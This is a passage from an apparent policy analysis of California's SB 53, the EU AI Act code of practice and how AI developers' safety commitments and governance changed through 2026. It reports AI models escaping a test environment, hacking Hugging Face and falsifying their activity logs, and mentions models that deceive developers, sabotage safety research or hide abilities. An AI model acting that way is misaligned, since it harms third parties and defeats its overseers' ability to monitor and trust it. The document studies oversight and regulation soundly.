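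Production figures alone will not show whether the safety management system has gained influence, because Boeing was not free to set its own pace. After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. If Boeing's own safety assessment led it to postpone an increase that the FAA had permitted, that would be better evidence.

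## California's frontier AI law and how developers responded

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lets each AI developer write its own safety rules and makes the developer follow them, whereas the FAA told Boeing what kind of safety system to build. Because companies choose what to promise, their promises are some evidence of how much top management will give up for safety.

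### A law that sets no safety standard

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required leading AI companies to have annual outside audits and keep a way to shut down their models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, left both requirements out of SB 53. A California Assembly analysis from July 2025 noted that SB 53 did not prescribe "any particular standards" for safety plans, and another Assembly analysis called its approach "very light-touch".

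*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the law relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them because they have much of the relevant expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better laws.

The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up above the computing threshold with revenue of $100 million must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious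 incidents, but does not need a safety framework.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades human control.

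| Duty | What a large frontier developer must do | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Compliance staff can write it, but executives may have to follow it when they approve a release |
| Transparency report | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and any outside evaluators' role when it releases a model | Safety and compliance staff |
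| Internal-use summary | Tell the state about catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | Safety and compliance staff |
| Incident report | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger | Safety and compliance staff |
| Whistleblower channel | Let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter | Staff can run it, but directors must receive the reports |

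The three-month interval is only a default, since a developer can tell the state in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule".

### Which duties reach top management

The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten subjects, including the internal governance that ensures the company carries out the rest. The law does not specify who should be in charge, whom that person reports to or whether they can stop a release, so a developer could meet the governance requirement by describing a committee of middle managers. American bank regulators, by contrast, require a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and a board committee.

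Another of the ten subjects bears more directly on top management's decisions. A developer must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Boeing lacked a detailed procedure of this kind for its business decisions. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the review, so a developer could comply by having its chief executive read a one-page summary on the morning of the launch, if that is what its framework describes.

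How strict the requirement is depends on what the developer promises. A developer that promises its head of safety a veto breaks the law if the chief executive overrides it, but one that promises only to consult the head of safety can legally reject their advice. The law can therefore strengthen safety staff who already have some influence, because they can help write the company's commitments and later cite them, but it does much less for staff whose managers never gave them any authority.

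The whistleblower rule is the only one that directly requires a company to inform its directors. The company must give staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks an anonymous reporting channel, and send monthly updates to those who use it on how it has responded. It must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

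However, directors may hear nothing if nobody uses the channel. The rule guarantees that bad news reaches them only when an employee has decided that ordinary management has failed. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, a report would also put a warning on record, and directors who ignored it could face a lawsuit like the one against Boeing's board, which might worry them more than SB 53's penalties.

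Those penalties are at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's privacy law allows a fine about twenty times as large for a company of that size. Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53 does not specify how to count a breach that lasts for weeks. The company pays the penalties, and no executive is required to pay personally.

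### What changed in the safety frameworks

California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so looking for an effect of the law means comparing what developers promise in them.

In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also describes the company's tiers of dangerous capability, its safeguards and its response to incidents. Anthropic said much of this had evolved from practices it had followed for years.

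Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The compliance framework is meant to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and the state can enforce it through SB 53's penalties. The voluntary policy, which Anthropic can change as it likes, describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

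In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to maintain a Responsible Scaling Officer and to let staff report breaches of the policy to this officer anonymously. SB 53 goes further by requiring companies to have an anonymous channel and to pass the reports on to the board, so one executive can no longer be the last person to see them. But it does not require any company to have such an officer.

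Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework lets a company set itself ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it falls short. But engineers and executives may find it harder to tell which document decides whether a model is ready, and safety staff who want to cite the law can rely only on the compliance framework. When a release is urgent, an executive could reasonably ask whether a safeguard is in that framework, and drop it if it is not.

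SB 53 can also apply to a developer's voluntary policy, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could break this rule, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's voluntary policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

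The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company does not stop the others. If Anthropic paused while its rivals were level with it, less careful companies could soon have the most capable models, and the world would be no safer. A company can slow down without losing its lead only if it is well ahead.

The argument against the new condition is that a promise to pause matters most in a close race. A company with a long lead has time to wait for its safeguards, and might do so without a promise. The condition removes the pledge when commercial pressure is strongest. It also lets Anthropic judge whether its own lead is significant. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

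The old pledge committed Anthropic to a course of action when safety conflicts with schedule, which is the strongest of the six signs of priority. Anthropic withdrew it less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law could not prevent this, because the pledge was in the company's voluntary policy and not in its compliance framework. Anthropic had written in December that the law ensured developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That was accurate for commitments in the framework, but a developer can still remove them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

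Anthropic's executives may have dropped the pledge without coming to care less about safety. They may have concluded that they would never keep it in a close race and preferred to admit that. An honest policy is more useful to outsiders than one the company would abandon under pressure. But without the pledge, neither the law nor the company's own rules would oblige it to stop in such a race.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

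In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following that framework.

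The dispute was about when the framework requires extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project thought a high cybersecurity rating was enough to require them. OpenAI said they were required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, so it released the model without the safeguards.

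OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's accompanying safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was uncertain. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The framework's effect therefore depended on what OpenAI did when it was unsure. It left the safeguards off unless tests confirmed the danger, and SB 53 does not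 require developers to keep safeguards on until tests rule the danger out.

According to Nolan, the release was part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to prefer the narrower reading. But its Safety Advisory Group took part in the decision, so OpenAI did not simply ignore its own process. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the group objected or whether the extra safeguards would have delayed the launch.

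Tyler Johnston, head of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and keep to it. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by mid-November 2026.

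If a case did reach court, OpenAI's good faith might not settle it. SB 53 has an exception for reasonable statements a company makes in good faith about its framework, but none for failing to follow the framework, so a judge would have to decide what the disputed passage required.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now it can face a penalty, so specific promises create a legal risk that vague ones do not. A company lawyer would have good reason to replace "we will not release the model until two outside teams have tested it" with "we will consider appropriate external testing". If many companies did this, their promises would be more binding under the law but would commit them to less.

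Anthropic's two documents fit this argument fairly well, because the company now keeps its own view of best practice out of the document written for regulators. Its decision to drop its pause pledge fits less well, because the pledge was in the voluntary policy, which SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework does not cover, and Semafor's account points to competition as the reason. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that vague wording can help a company once a framework is binding. It would be evidence that the law weakens promises only if OpenAI had made the wording vaguer because of the law.

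The size of the penalty is another reason for doubt. A delay of a few weeks could easily cost a leading developer more than $1 million, so a company that valued a safeguard would be unlikely to delete it from its framework to avoid that sum. However, companies also face legal risk outside SB 53. California later sued OpenAI under older laws that also cover voluntary statements, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards. Moving a promise into a voluntary policy therefore protects a company only partially, and its lawyers may advise it to promise less everywhere.

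SB 53 makes it easier to notice when a developer weakens its safety promises. A developer's safety framework must address all ten subjects the law lists, and the developer must publish its reasons for any material change. Journalists and employees can compare versions of the framework. This could discourage a company from deleting a well-known promise, but it does little about a framework that was vague from the start.

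Researchers could test the argument by counting the promises in successive versions of each company's framework that name both a specific trigger and a specific action. They could also compare large developers with frontier developers below the $500 million threshold, which don't have to publish or follow a framework. With so few companies, a statistical test would be unreliable, but a pattern of companies deleting such promises shortly before January 2026 would be hard to explain otherwise. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

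### A serious incident outside the law

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

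SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, caused either by a loss of control or by someone who gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Mission Local reports that the models had falsified parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied, though the emergency office evidently disagreed.

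Near misses are often the best evidence of what executives do with a warning, because the company can still choose how to respond. California's reporting duty mostly starts after someone dies, so it will miss them. Companies' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. AI executives therefore won't be able to use the incident reports to see how their companies rank against competitors, as American chemical companies could with public data.

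OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI had not supported the law until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

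A company gives up little by asking for a stricter law if it already plans to do what the law would require, and it benefits if its rivals have to do the same. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendment failed. Doing so without the amendment would mean putting more resources into safety than the law requires, which would be better evidence that OpenAI prioritises safety than its support for the amendment.

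On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and put growth and rapid development before safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

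The older laws also give the state stronger remedies. The Associated Press reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers dangerous. Under SB 53, he could seek only capped penalties for failing to follow a framework. Top management can pay a penalty and carry on, but that would be much harder under a court order about how the company tests its models.

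### When a weak standard could reduce safety

SB 53 sets a low minimum, and a low minimum can sometimes be worse than none. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to work out when this happens. In their model, a developer first builds a general-purpose AI system. A specialist, such as a company that makes software for hospitals, then adapts and sells it. Both can invest in performance and in safety, and they share the revenue:

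developer's profit = δ × revenue − developer's investment cost

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × revenue − specialist's investment cost

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies before either invests. The developer can therefore predict what the specialist will have to do.

This simplified example uses invented figures and leaves out performance. Suppose each point of safety adds $100,000 to revenue that the two companies split equally, and adding *x* points costs either company $1,000 × *x*². Without regulation, each company adds 25 points, because a 26th would cost it $51,000 and earn it only $50,000.

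| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $1.875m | $1.875m |
| 40 for the finished product | 0 | 40 | 40 | $2.000m | $0.400m |
| 30 for the developer | 30 | 25 | 55 | $1.850m | $2.125m |
| 40 for the developer, 80 for the finished product | 40 | 40 | 80 | $2.400m | $2.400m |

When only the finished product must reach 40, the developer stops investing in safety and leaves it to the specialist. The developer loses $500,000 of revenue but saves $625,000. The specialist does just enough to comply, so the product is less safe than it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that some weak standards backfire across a broad class of such games, but never when the regulator sets a minimum for the developer alone.

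In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each would like the product to be safer if the other shared the cost, but neither can trust the other to do so. A high enough minimum for both solves this because neither can leave the work to the other. Executives might therefore welcome a strict standard for commercial reasons, without caring more about safety.

SB 53 puts its duties on developers, so it does not create the conditions under which regulation backfires in the model. But the model's more hopeful results do not apply either, because they depend on a safety level set by the government and strict penalties for missing it. SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks and caps each penalty at $1 million. The model also treats safety as a single number that customers pay for. Customers may well pay for software that makes fewer mistakes, but they have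 less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

The model also has only one developer, so it omits the competition that seems to have mattered when Anthropic dropped its pledge. Each company in the model has already worked out its most profitable level of safety, and cuts back only when someone else has to make up the difference. India's most generous companies cut their social spending even though nobody had to replace it. AI executives could likewise treat a legal minimum as a benchmark, even under a rule that does not backfire in the model.

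### New York, Illinois and California's next proposals

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53 but with stronger requirements, and OpenAI has backed both. WXXI News reported in October that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that developers must register from November 2026. Registration will show which companies the law covers but very little about their priorities. The large developers already have duties under SB 53, so only changes that go beyond those duties could be attributed to New York's law.

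Illinois requires audits, which could reveal much more. Developers have voluntarily let outsiders investigate, but they can restrict what the outsiders examine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to 18 days of records. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and corrected the failure. Top management's decisions would be most visible in those areas.

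An auditor with full access could check when executives received a risk assessment and whether they had already announced the release date. But an auditor might only confirm that the required documents exist, much as American judges came to accept the existence of equal-opportunity offices as evidence of fair treatment. An auditor who depends on the developer for repeat business also has a reason to avoid awkward questions. A new California law, AB 1405, tries to address this by creating a register of AI auditors and setting standards for their independence. Another, SB 813, provides for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety.

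On 18 November 2026 the state recommended going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent testing would take place throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature has not yet turned these recommendations into law.

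| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Evidence about top management that it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits (Illinois) | Passed | Whether executives followed their own framework when a release was urgent |
| State-set baseline standards (California) | Proposed | How much companies do beyond the standard, and whether the most careful ones cut back to it |
| Independent testing at every stage (California) | Proposed | Whether poor results delayed training or release |
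| Verified shutdown plans (California) | Proposed | Who can stop a model, and whether anyone has done so |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement (California) | Proposed | Whether companies stop short of the limit or always work up to it |

Baseline standards would bring California closer to the situation that Laufer and colleagues modelled. According to the announcement, the standards would apply to all AI companies, which could include those that adapt other companies' models. If they do, a weak standard for finished products could lead developers to leave safety work to their customers. The model therefore gives the state a reason to set a demanding minimum for developers as well.

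State standards would also make it easier to tell which safety work is voluntary. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks but are legally required to follow them, so compliance may reflect conviction or fear of a penalty. If the state set the minimum, researchers could look at what each company did beyond it, as they did with social spending in India. They would need to record what companies were doing before the standard took effect to tell whether the most careful companies had cut back.

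Independent testing would produce results with dates, which auditors could compare with a company's decisions. Suppose testers find in March that a model can disable its monitoring, and the company has planned to release it in April. If the law would allow the release with a warning to users, but the company postpones it until it has fixed the problem, top management has put safety ahead of its schedule. If the law forbids the release, the delay shows only that the company obeyed the law.

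A shutdown ordered by the state is also weak evidence of how senior executives prioritise safety, because the company has little choice. The evidence would be stronger if the shutdown plan authorised a named employee to stop a model, that employee did so during an important training run, and senior executives accepted the lost time without reassigning the employee.

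## The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models

The European Union's code of practice assigns responsibility for safety at each level of a company, from the board down to the managers of particular products, whereas California's law lets each developer decide who inside the company is responsible. The EU can also impose much larger fines than California, and since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market.

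### Legal duties and a voluntary way to meet them

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on the providers of models with "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this legally as covering dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

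CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises these providers' main duties as testing their models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models against theft and attack. The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies that detail. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it meets the Act's duties by following the code, while a company that does not sign must still convince the Commission in some other way that it meets them.

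The chapter on severe risks, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to write a safety framework that defines tiers of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and hold it back or withdraw it if necessary.

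The company sets its own standard for what is acceptable, as in California, but has to justify it to the regulator and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for the chance that tests have underestimated the model. Under the code, a company as unsure of a model's autonomy as OpenAI was with GPT-5.3-Codex would have to explain why its margin covered the uncertainty, although the code does not specify how wide the margin should be.

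The framework must also be "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept at the time. This standard should rise as safety methods improve, so a careful company cannot fall back to a permanent minimum, as generous companies could under India's fixed 2% rule. But because the standard depends partly on what the leading companies do, it would be harder to enforce if they all relaxed their safety practices together.

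### Responsibility from the board down

The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company automatically satisfies this part of the code if it fills them as follows, where appropriate to its risks:

| Role | Who holds it | A cheap way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Add AI risk to the audit committee's remit and discuss it once a year |
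| Ownership | Executives who run risky activities, such as the head of research | Add a sentence to their job descriptions |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products | Give the title to the company's chief lawyer |
| Assurance | A chief auditor or similar, with support from an internal audit team | Check that the required documents exist |

The code combines the American and British approaches to bank risk. The executive in the third row resembles a chief risk officer. Under the second row, the people who run the business are responsible for its risks, so they have less excuse to leave caution to a specialist. However, the code doesn't let regulators fine an executive who neglects the role, and it doesn't give the monitoring executive power to stop a release.

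The main evidence the code requires is a description, in the company's safety framework, of who is responsible for what. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must receive an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its approval. A chart of titles and responsibilities would not show whether a company's safety executive regularly delays launches or has never delayed one.

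The model report reveals more, because in it a signatory must explain to the AI Office why each new model's risks are acceptable and how it decided to proceed. If the board committee saw the test results only after the chief executive had announced a release date, an accurate account would show this. But a company can write "the committee reviewed the assessment" without saying when. The AI Office could ask for more detail, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions on risk and provide the information on request.

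A list of appointments is enough to satisfy the code's rule on responsibility. If the AI Office checks only the appointments, it could make the same mistake as the American judges who deferred to equal-opportunity offices.

### Adequate resources and a healthy risk culture

The board and senior executives must also oversee the resources given to people with these responsibilities, and make sure those resources are appropriate to the risks. The code lists staff, money, information and computing power, but sets no amounts. A company could comply on paper by having its board approve the existing annual safety budget. It could make that budget look larger by counting engineers who work mostly on products, much as Australian employers could count wages and travel as training costs.

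Computing power is probably the most useful of the four for judging priorities, because safety tests compete with product development for the same chips. If safety staff ask for 5% of a month's computing power and receive 2%, someone decided another use mattered more. That decision may have been reasonable, but it leaves a record that an outsider can question.

The code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company that finishes a model on 1 June and wants to release it on 15 June would have to delay the launch, start testing an earlier version, or argue that less time was enough. Its choice would show something about how it weighs safety against its schedule.

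The requirement for a healthy risk culture is the easiest to meet superficially. The code's examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys on whether employees feel able to raise concerns. A company could send an email from the chief executive, run a short course and report a favourable survey. This would reveal little about what employees had learned, as with Boeing's count of completed safety courses.

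Some of the code's other examples are harder to fake. One is that employees use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. An auditor could select ten reports and trace what happened to each. A channel that nobody uses is hard to interpret because staff may have no concerns or may be afraid to raise them.

Ready-made text also lowers the cost of compliance, which helps small developers that cannot afford a team of lawyers. The research group METR (2025) released a template framework into the public domain, and a later version has headings for adequate resources and a healthy risk culture. Because companies can copy these sections, their inclusion in a company's framework is very weak evidence of what its executives do.

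### Who signed, and what was new to them

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. An earlier version listed 28, but none of the eight names that later disappeared were among the best-known developers.

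Google signed the code with reservations about the Act's possible unintended consequences. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI said a portion of the Act and code promoted safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach.

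Meta refused to sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This gave companies a commercial reason to sign, regardless of what their executives thought about safety.

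Much of what the code requires already existed at some of these companies:

| Practice | Earlier examples | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published one by 2024 | An unredacted copy for the regulator, and a yearly assessment that lists any breaches |
| Report on a new model | Developers published "system cards" | A detailed justification for going ahead, sent to the regulator |
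| Named officer | Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer | An executive who does not also run research or products |
| Board oversight | OpenAI's board formed a safety committee in 2024 | A specific committee or independent body responsible for systemic risk |
| External evaluation | Developers invited outside testers on terms they negotiated | Outside testing before release as the normal rule |

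*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described the required frameworks and model reports as essentially documents that companies already produced, but CSET thought the chapter went far beyond industry practice. Both views are defensible, because the documents were familiar but sending them unredacted to a regulator that can fine the company for misleading information was new.

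The rules on outside testers are the clearest addition. Evaluators must be financially independent of the company and receive adequate time and access, including to versions of the model with few safeguards. After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days. A company can skip outside testing before release if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. A company could benefit from a half-hearted search under the second exception, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

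These evaluators examine the model rather than the company's management, so they might discover that it can help with a cyberattack but would not normally learn whether the chief executive hesitated before releasing it.

A change in a company's management since July 2025 may have causes other than the code. Anthropic's compliance framework of December 2025 was meant to satisfy California's law as well as other regulations, and a board committee created in September 2026 might be a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face that summer. Meta, which is subject to the Act but not the code, allows a limited comparison. If signatories separated safety oversight from product management and Meta did not, the code would be a plausible reason, but with so few companies the difference could easily have another cause.

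### A fine of 600 times the Californian penalty

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the largest fine for a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently:

maximum fine = the greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year

Once a company's annual turnover exceeds €500 million, its maximum fine is 3% of that turnover. A company with $20 billion in turnover could therefore pay up to $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes' revenue for the same company.

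The difference could alter a decision about a release. Suppose the company would earn an extra $30 million by launching a month before its safety tests are finished. If its executives consider only the money, an expected penalty will deter them when:

probability of the fine × size of the fine > extra profit

If a company saved $30 million by not complying, the expected cost of a $600 million EU fine would exceed that saving if the chance of being fined were above 5%. With a single Californian penalty of $1 million, the company would be $29 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. The gap between the two penalties may be smaller in practice, because Californian penalties for several violations could add up and the EU might impose far less than its maximum.

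Rapid growth also weakens the European fine, because the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover. A company whose annual turnover has since grown from $20 billion to $60 billion would pay at most 1% of its current turnover. The company pays the fine, not the executives who approved the release.

Losing access to the EU market could cost a company more than a fine. If a model earned $5 billion a year there, a 60-day restriction would cost about $820 million in revenue. It would also affect the launch, which executives are likely to care about more than a fine imposed years later.

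### The Commission's first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But enforcement does not start until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, according to EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

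The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test a model itself.

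The subjects Mondaq lists for the first set do not include board oversight, resources or risk culture. It makes sense for a new regulator to start with matters it can check technically. But companies will learn from its questions what it considers important, and if it rarely asks about the management commitments, executives may treat them as a formality.

The Commission did not publicly name the companies it had contacted. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other companies during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also saw a clear danger that competitive pressure would lead companies to release products without testing them enough.

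On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and noted that the requests did not in themselves establish any breach. No fine or market restriction under these powers had become public by early December. A serious investigation could easily take more than four months, so it is too early to judge enforcement.

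Companies may still have noticed a change. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office had been very cooperative before August but now expected providers to be ready. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he has direct experience of the office's approach but also a business interest in persuading companies to prepare. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could give it information that company reports leave out.

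### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before selling it, or without ever selling it. Employees may have it write code, run experiments or help design its successor, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers would get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines whether the AI Act covers such use.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes research before that point. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers more. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its introductory recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. On their reading, the Act would cover a model connected to the company's code and tools, and the exemption for scientific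 research would not apply to a model that helps develop commercial products. This reading is reasonable, but they acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

Even if their reading is right, the AI Office would learn little about models that stay inside the company. Signatories must give the office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Until then, the office mainly receives the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it to build the next one and releases it in September, the office might not receive a full report for eight months.

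Gradual changes create another gap. Signatories must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but they decide what counts as material. Engineers could make 60 small updates that each raise a test score by half a point. No single update would seem important, but the total gain would be 30 points. The code also requires regular tests, but these would help only if the company compared the results with the original score.

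California addresses internal use more directly, by requiring regular summaries of the risks, but the European code is stronger on incident reporting. California's emergency office did not consider the attack on Hugging Face reportable, whereas the EU code requires a first report within five days if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether that requirement would cover a model still in testing, because of the same unsettled question of scope.

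Internal use also makes a delayed launch harder to interpret. A company that postpones a release for three months gives up less if its own researchers use the model throughout, so the delay is weaker evidence that the company puts safety first. The evidence would be stronger if the company also restricted internal use until it had fixed the problem.

### Whether a regulator can see what management puts first

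The AI Office can compare what executives knew with what they did, although it cannot observe what they value. For a given release, it could ask when the company set the launch date, when safety staff reported a problem, who received the report, and what changed afterwards.

A company asked for an example of good risk management will describe a launch it delayed. If the office instead picked several releases itself, including some without incidents, it could see how often safety staff asked for more time and how often they got it. Few requests might mean the staff had little to object to or had learned not to ask, so officials would also need to interview them privately.

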